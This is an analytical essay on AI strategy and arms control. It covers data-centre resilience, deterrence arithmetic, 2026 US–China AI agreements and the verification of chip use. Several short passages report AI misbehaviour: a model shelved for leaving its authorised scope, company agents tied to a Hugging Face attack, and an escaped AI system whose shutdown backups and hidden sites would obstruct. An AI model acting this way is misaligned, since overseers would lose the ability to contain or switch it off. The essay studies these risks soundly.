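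Spare capacity has already been tested in war. Amazon divides each region of its cloud service into zones with separate power supplies, so that a fault in one does not stop the others. Magzimof reports in *Our first data center security lesson in Israel* that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and disabled two of the region's three zones. He takes this as a reason to disperse data centres. The strikes also suggest that backups designed for accidents may be too few in a war, because an enemy can attack the backups as well.

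Resilience lowers *G*, the attacker's gain, in the deterrence condition *a* × *s* × *w* × *C* > *G*. In the earlier sabotage example, the attacker expected to lose 30 and gain 100, so it attacked. If spare capacity reduced its gain to 25, it would not attack, even if the victim were no better at identifying attackers and no more willing to retaliate.

This matters most where attribution is slow. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and jobs and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players, acting as American officials, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. A government whose data centres are still running has more time to do this. But as Mueller points out, resilience will not discourage attacks that cost almost nothing.

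### What protection costs

Suppose an AI project has 12 months of work left. If all the work is at one site, an attack that destroys the site adds 24 months, for a total of 36. Spreading the work over six sites makes it take 10% longer, or 13.2 months. If an attack at the start destroys two of the six, two thirds of the computing power remains and the work takes 19.8 months. Spreading the work adds 1.2 months if nobody attacks and saves 16.2 months if somebody does. With these invented figures, it shortens the expected time if the chance of an attack is above about 7%. If spreading the work slowed it by 30% instead of 10%, that threshold would be 22%.

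The government might think an attack that likely while the company that has to pay does not. Mueller admits that private firms may resist such sacrifices and that Washington has limited influence over them. The blog objects that the paper calls Rideout a relatively low-cost strategy without showing it, and that resilience may slow innovation in the middle of a race. The example suggests the objection holds for heavy measures, such as moving data centres underground, but a second power line or a stock of spare transformers would slow research very little. If companies stop at cheap measures, though, the attacker can look for whatever remains exposed, as Mueller says of partial defences in general.

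### The belief that the first state wins for good

According to the blog, the paper disputes the belief that the first state to reach AGI will dominate for good, and argues that an all-out sprint makes sense only if five conditions all hold. The United States must reach AGI first, the benefits must arrive quickly and must last, rivals must not attack beforehand, and American society must cope with the disruption. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

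They are connected, in a way that makes the sprint look worse. The faster and more lasting the expected advantage, the more reason a rival has to attack before anyone gains it. Frelinger and Mueller therefore need to show only that nobody can count on a first-mover advantage and that fear of it is dangerous even if unfounded, not that the advantage is an illusion. Mueller advises the American government not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have a louder voice and every incentive to oversell it.

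Richard Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, takes a middle position in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He calls the first-mover advantage in hacking "significant but perishable". Whoever gets new AI tools first can repair its own software before others attack it, or plant flaws in an opponent's systems. This supports Rideout's argument that victory is unlikely to be permanent, but makes its relaxed approach to winning harder to defend, because whoever leads early has a chance to become resilient before anyone else can attack.

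### Protected weapons and exposed cities

Cold War stability depended on missiles that could survive an attack and cities that could not. MAIM treats AI projects like the cities, leaving them exposed so that their owners show restraint, whereas Rideout treats them like the missiles and protects them. A country cannot follow both policies fully, as Mueller recognised in 2025 when he wrote that it is impossible to maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

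He also doubted that a country could adopt vulnerability as a policy. During the Cold War, cities stayed exposed mainly because missile defence was physically difficult, and few Americans welcomed that exposure. The American AI industry is large, partly redundant and spread among private firms, so keeping it fragile enough to reassure China would be hard physically and politically. MAIM's supporters reply that the largest data centres are difficult to protect quickly, which may be true for several years. But if Mueller is right about the longer run, MAIM depends on a weakness that companies will gradually remove for their own reasons.

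Rideout's comparison of protected data centres to protected missiles has a problem. Putting a missile in a silo preserved the ability to retaliate without threatening the other side's protected missiles, so McNamara could see some good in a Soviet force as secure as his own. But a protected data centre may be used to design a system that finds those missiles. Chinese leaders can tolerate an American data centre they cannot disable if they are confident that their nuclear forces will survive whatever it produces. Otherwise, protecting it takes away their last chance to stop the project short of war. Rideout therefore depends heavily on James Fearon's argument that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, and on Beijing believing it.

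Mueller thinks most resilience measures should worry nobody because they add little offensive power. The blog's objection is that the strategy assumes Chinese leaders reason as RAND analysts do (mirror-imaging), when they might instead see hardened data centres as preparation for a breakout. Both can be right about different measures, since patched software and spare generators look like ordinary prudence but a secret site surrounded by decoys does not. Concealment also makes it harder to promise restraint. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state has to make its AI industry visible before it can prove that it is complying with anything.

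Beijing will also judge the protection by what else Washington is doing. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security wants American agencies to examine how they might disrupt a Chinese AGI project. He lists missile strikes on data centres as the last and most dangerous option. The protection looks defensive on its own, but if Washington is also planning such strikes, it looks like a way to withstand Chinese retaliation.

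### Outlasting a rival's superintelligence

The blog's most serious objection is that a rival's self-improving AI would keep getting stronger, whereas a nuclear attack ends and leaves the surviving forces as useful as before. Riding out the AI's arrival might only postpone "strategic irrelevance".

Resilience alone cannot solve this problem, so the strategy depends on countermeasures. Suppose a rival introduces a new kind of weapon every 24 months and the United States needs six months to counter each one. The United States is then exposed a quarter of the time. If AI shortens the rival's interval to six months while the American response time stays the same, the United States is always exposed. If AI also shortens the response time to six weeks, the exposure returns to a quarter. Rideout can therefore work, but a state following it still has to keep its own AI close to the most advanced.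 The United States can reasonably hope to do this, but a country far behind has less reason to.

Fearon offers some support. He expects better targeting to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, and he thinks countries can protect conventional missiles much as they protect nuclear ones. But he says a state could gain a large advantage in attacking, at least for a time, if it could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems. He does not know whether that is realistic. Mueller's chapter assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. If Miles Brundage's forecast in the same collection is right, there would be much less time.

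The new intelligence centre would have to give early warning. The blog says the paper contradicts itself here, because it criticises MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but then relies on spies to notice dangerous uses of AI. These are different tasks, because a fleet of submarine-hunting drones is much easier to notice than an improvement in a model, although this reply is weaker for cyberweapons.

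### Accidents and escaped systems

Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on conflict between states and acknowledge that AI raises other concerns. In 2025 Mueller set aside the possibility of AI taking control of weapons and starting wars by itself, judging it unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Other RAND work applies the idea of resilience to harm from AI itself. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to recur, as accidents do with other complex technologies, and argues that a country that handles them well could overtake the one that took the early lead. If accidents cut the leader's annual economic growth from 10% to 6% and a rival's from 8% to 7%, the rival would grow faster.

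That reasoning works for accidents a country can recover from. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises about a robot insurgency, in which participants wanted stronger infrastructure, better tools for analysing AI and cyber threats, and a detailed response plan before the crisis began. Infrastructure that keeps hospitals powered during a war would also help during such an insurgency. But extra protection for the AI could make matters worse, because if a system has escaped its owner's control, the people trying to switch it off face the same obstacles as a foreign saboteur, including backup power, hidden sites and spare copies in allied countries.

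## The 2026 AI accords and Cold War arms control

A country can protect its own data centres on its own, but it needs an agreement to limit what a rival builds. The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to reach one. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The agreements that people now cite as models for AI came much later.

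| Agreement | Years after the first bomb | What the parties accepted | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 18 | A direct line between the two governments | Equipment, and staff at both ends day and night |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them | Inspectors to account for nuclear material |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | 27 | Ceilings on missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites, and a promise not to hide launchers from them |
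| INF Treaty, 1987 | 42 | The destruction of 2,692 missiles of short and medium range | Inspectors at the other side's bases and factories |

The hotline was the easiest agreement to reach because neither side had to give anything up. During the Cuban missile crisis, one long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in translation. The hotline, a pair of teletype machines, cut this to minutes. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were on a rescue mission.

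The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere a few weeks after agreeing on the hotline, but they did not limit the number of their missiles until 1972, five years after the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads. The 27 years between the first atomic bombs and that limit included the Cuban missile crisis, so they are not a safe timetable to follow. If AI makes technology advance ten times faster, the same amount of change would arrive in under three years, and the SALT talks alone took two and a half years.

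### The September agreements

By this standard, AI diplomacy has been quick. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than four years later, on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, and the Chinese State Council confirmed the agreement the next day.

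*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said both leaders had agreed on that name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The State Council and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI". The Americans expected the next round "by November", while the Chinese expected it "in November". The choice of term mattered a little because Trump did not order officials to propose a definition of SI until four days later, after Washington had already agreed to report "SI incidents".

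The leaders also spoke differently about AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

The announcements commit the two governments to exchange views and create the channel, but do not limit what either country builds. The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold,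 such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about companies rather than countries. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

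Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor then does the same, and both report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

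This is a little harsh, since most of these companies had not accepted an outside auditor before. Ordinary companies also choose their own accountants, and their accounts are still useful. But unlike falsifying accounts, ignoring this accord isn't illegal.

The two September agreements also leave a gap between them. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, but under the accord, the reports go to a company's own board. A 2025 California law requires developers to report certain serious incidents to a state agency, but usually gives them 15 days. Johnson could explain the aircraft in 1967 because he knew where they were going, but the United States would have had nothing to send through such a channel until the ninth day, when OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

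### What the November meetings added

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks. Both men have direct access to their presidents, but neither runs an army or an intelligence service. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

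The two countries' armed forces also hold talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the two governments later agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability. But a line of communication doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

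On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account of what Washington wanted. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Gilad Abiri's opinion essay in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argued for a similar agenda and proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Testing is a promising subject because a country can show its rival how to detect a dangerous model without giving it a more capable one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments chose 27 November for the next round of talks.

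Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

The next day Bessent announced something more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That would go well beyond the promise Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", did not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding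 did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

A Czech article, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed confirmation, an officer could approve a plan at dawn, let software choose 200 targets during the day, and truthfully say that a human had been involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

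| Agreement | Who agreed | What they agreed to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | The US and Chinese governments | Exchange views and warn each other of incidents | No public threshold for a warning |
| White House Accord, September | Trump and six executives | Monitor models, with internal and outside checks | No legal force |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Involve humans in military decisions | No written text |

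None of this slowed the competition over chips. Washington tightened its export restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he thought talks could still help each government understand the risks.

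### Companies as parties

In Cold War negotiations, each delegation represented the government that owned the missiles, but much of the restraint in AI during 2026 came from companies. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No treaty or government order required this. By December the UK AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

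Some company heads have proposed going further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress the technology and would not allow it.

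Chinese leaders would have trouble telling what American policy was. If OpenAI holds a model back, they can't assume that Google or xAI will do the same, and OpenAI could still release the model next month. If five American companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to an informal pause for a year, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59%, so Chinese leaders would be unwise to count on the pause.

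In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks that writers on AI and nuclear weapons have paid too little attention to who is in command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that people may later misuse to harm millions. Gibbons finds the analogy helpful to the extent that a great deal depends on one person in both cases. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

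The idea of a balance between states is also harder to apply to AI because neither government fully controls the companies that build it. The US president can order the armed forces to hold fire but may have no quick legal way to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Beijing has more power over its companies and, Gulf News reports, has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. But it has also let companies publish models that nobody can recall. If a company's actions break its government's promise of restraint, the rival government has to guess whether this was a deliberate decision or a failure of control.

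A government could solve this by taking over the companies' most advanced work, as the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Gibbons cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The president would then have a chain of command, and Beijing would know whom to negotiate with. But Beijing would also see a commercial product become a state weapons programme, and the security dilemma suggests that it would respond in kind. A takeover could therefore make the balance easier to negotiate but also more dangerous.

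The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a less drastic precedent. It covers private factories because chemicals used in ink and pesticides can also be used to make nerve agents. Each member state must pass laws that bind its own companies, and international inspectors visit the plants. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty and took part in trial inspections. Arms control can therefore work with private ownership if a government is willing to regulate, but Trump has ruled out the kind of regulation that this would probably require.

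Gibbons also says that safety is a neglected part of the analogy. Since 1968 the American standard has been that a nuclear weapon in normal storage or use must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going off by accident during its lifetime. Engineers can work towards that number because they know exactly which event they are trying to prevent, and a safety switch does not make the bomb less powerful. An AI company can't specify what it must prevent in the same way, because its model can do harm by working as designed when a criminal uses it, or by pursuing an assigned task in a way that nobody expected. A promise to make AI "safe" before release is therefore much harder to write into a treaty than a promise to fit locks on warheads.

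### What inspectors could count

Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, which is partly why SALT didn't limit warheads. The United States was also ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile and did not want to stop. Both sides stayed within their launcher limits while the number of warheads rose steeply.

Chips and algorithms could repeat this pattern. Inspectors could estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power supply. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, so a site using 140 megawatts could hold about 100,000 of them. But power use would not reveal better algorithms. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate,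 three years after two countries agreed on a ceiling, they could train models under it that would have needed about 23 times as much computing at the time of the agreement.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In a 2023 article on dual-use technology, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how many secrets they will see when they do. An agreement is hardest to reach when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, because inspectors with enough access to detect cheating also have enough access to spy.

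AI is harder to inspect than missiles were without giving away the technology. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked that the canisters leaving it did not contain a banned missile. They could tell from the size and shape of the contents, without learning how to build them. An inspector who read an AI model's code and parameters would have everything needed to copy it.

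Some researchers want to build the checks into the hardware so that inspectors see less. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors recommended developing security features for AI chips, so that a company could prove facts about its work without revealing the rest. Nvidia has since built one such feature, a protected mode in which a chip can certify what software it is running.

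Hardware could also confirm where a chip is. A server in Singapore could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. This would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, but a company in Shenzhen could still be renting the chip remotely, the practice that Washington's latest restrictions target.

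In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are used for. Chips would occasionally save a sample of the parameters they were training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the samples matched. Inspectors would need to examine only some of the chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the 10,000.

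If the 10,000 chips are in a building that the country never declared, the chance is zero. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, which hid a weapons programme from them until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Even the manufacturer may not know where all its chips are. Jensen Huang told a congressional hearing in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

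American chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, but they may also be weakening a means of verifying a later agreement. According to Gulf News, Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, because Washington has restricted access to Nvidia's. A guarantee built into American chips will therefore cover less and less of China's computing. Washington could ask for similar features in Chinese chips, but it would then have to trust hardware made by its rival.

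Governments sometimes sign arms control treaties that have no means of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it behind a civilian front. The United States had closed its own programme and did not learn the scale of the Soviet one until defectors described it around the end of the Cold War. Governments would be similarly tempted to cheat on an AI treaty that relied on their word, and they could more easily disguise the work as civilian.

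### The case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and that it has neither. He describes two barely controlled races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. He wants somebody to write an AI equivalent of Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), which argued that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible.

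History supports him on one important point, that rivals can limit weapons without liking each other. On 8 May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading. He still went to Moscow two weeks later and signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty. During this period of détente, the superpowers managed their rivalry without ending it. Likewise, new chip restrictions three days before a summit need not prevent an agreement on AI. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Rivals can pursue these aims without trusting each other, but they need some way to detect cheating.

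Détente also came after the superpowers had accepted, by 1972, that neither could disarm the other. The ABM Treaty protected that situation by keeping missile defences small. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, both still hope for a decisive lead in AI. McGuire observes that the United States is ahead but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both a reason to avoid limits. SALT's negotiators could also define a missile launcher, whereas AI negotiators would have to agree on what to limit in a technology used mostly in offices and hospitals.

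Some critics object that "arms race" is the wrong description. If the competition is mostly commercial, a doctrine written for an arms race could turn it into one. The Manhattan Project's scientists believed they were racing Germany, but in 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. American investigators found this out only in late 1944, and the project continued anyway. Rendall and colleagues fear that China could also be wrongly assumed to be racing, and could start racing in response.

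Ferguson could reply that the two governments already treat AI as a strategic contest, whatever their companies want, and that the chip restrictions are evidence of it. That is true, but a government can race against an opponent who has stopped, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. Information about what the other side is doing would correct such a mistake, and the dialogue might provide it if the two countries exchange test results as well as testing methods. An incident channel is worth having even if there is no race, but a ceiling on computing power would then be much harder to justify, because both countries would give up useful AI to prevent a contest that neither had chosen.
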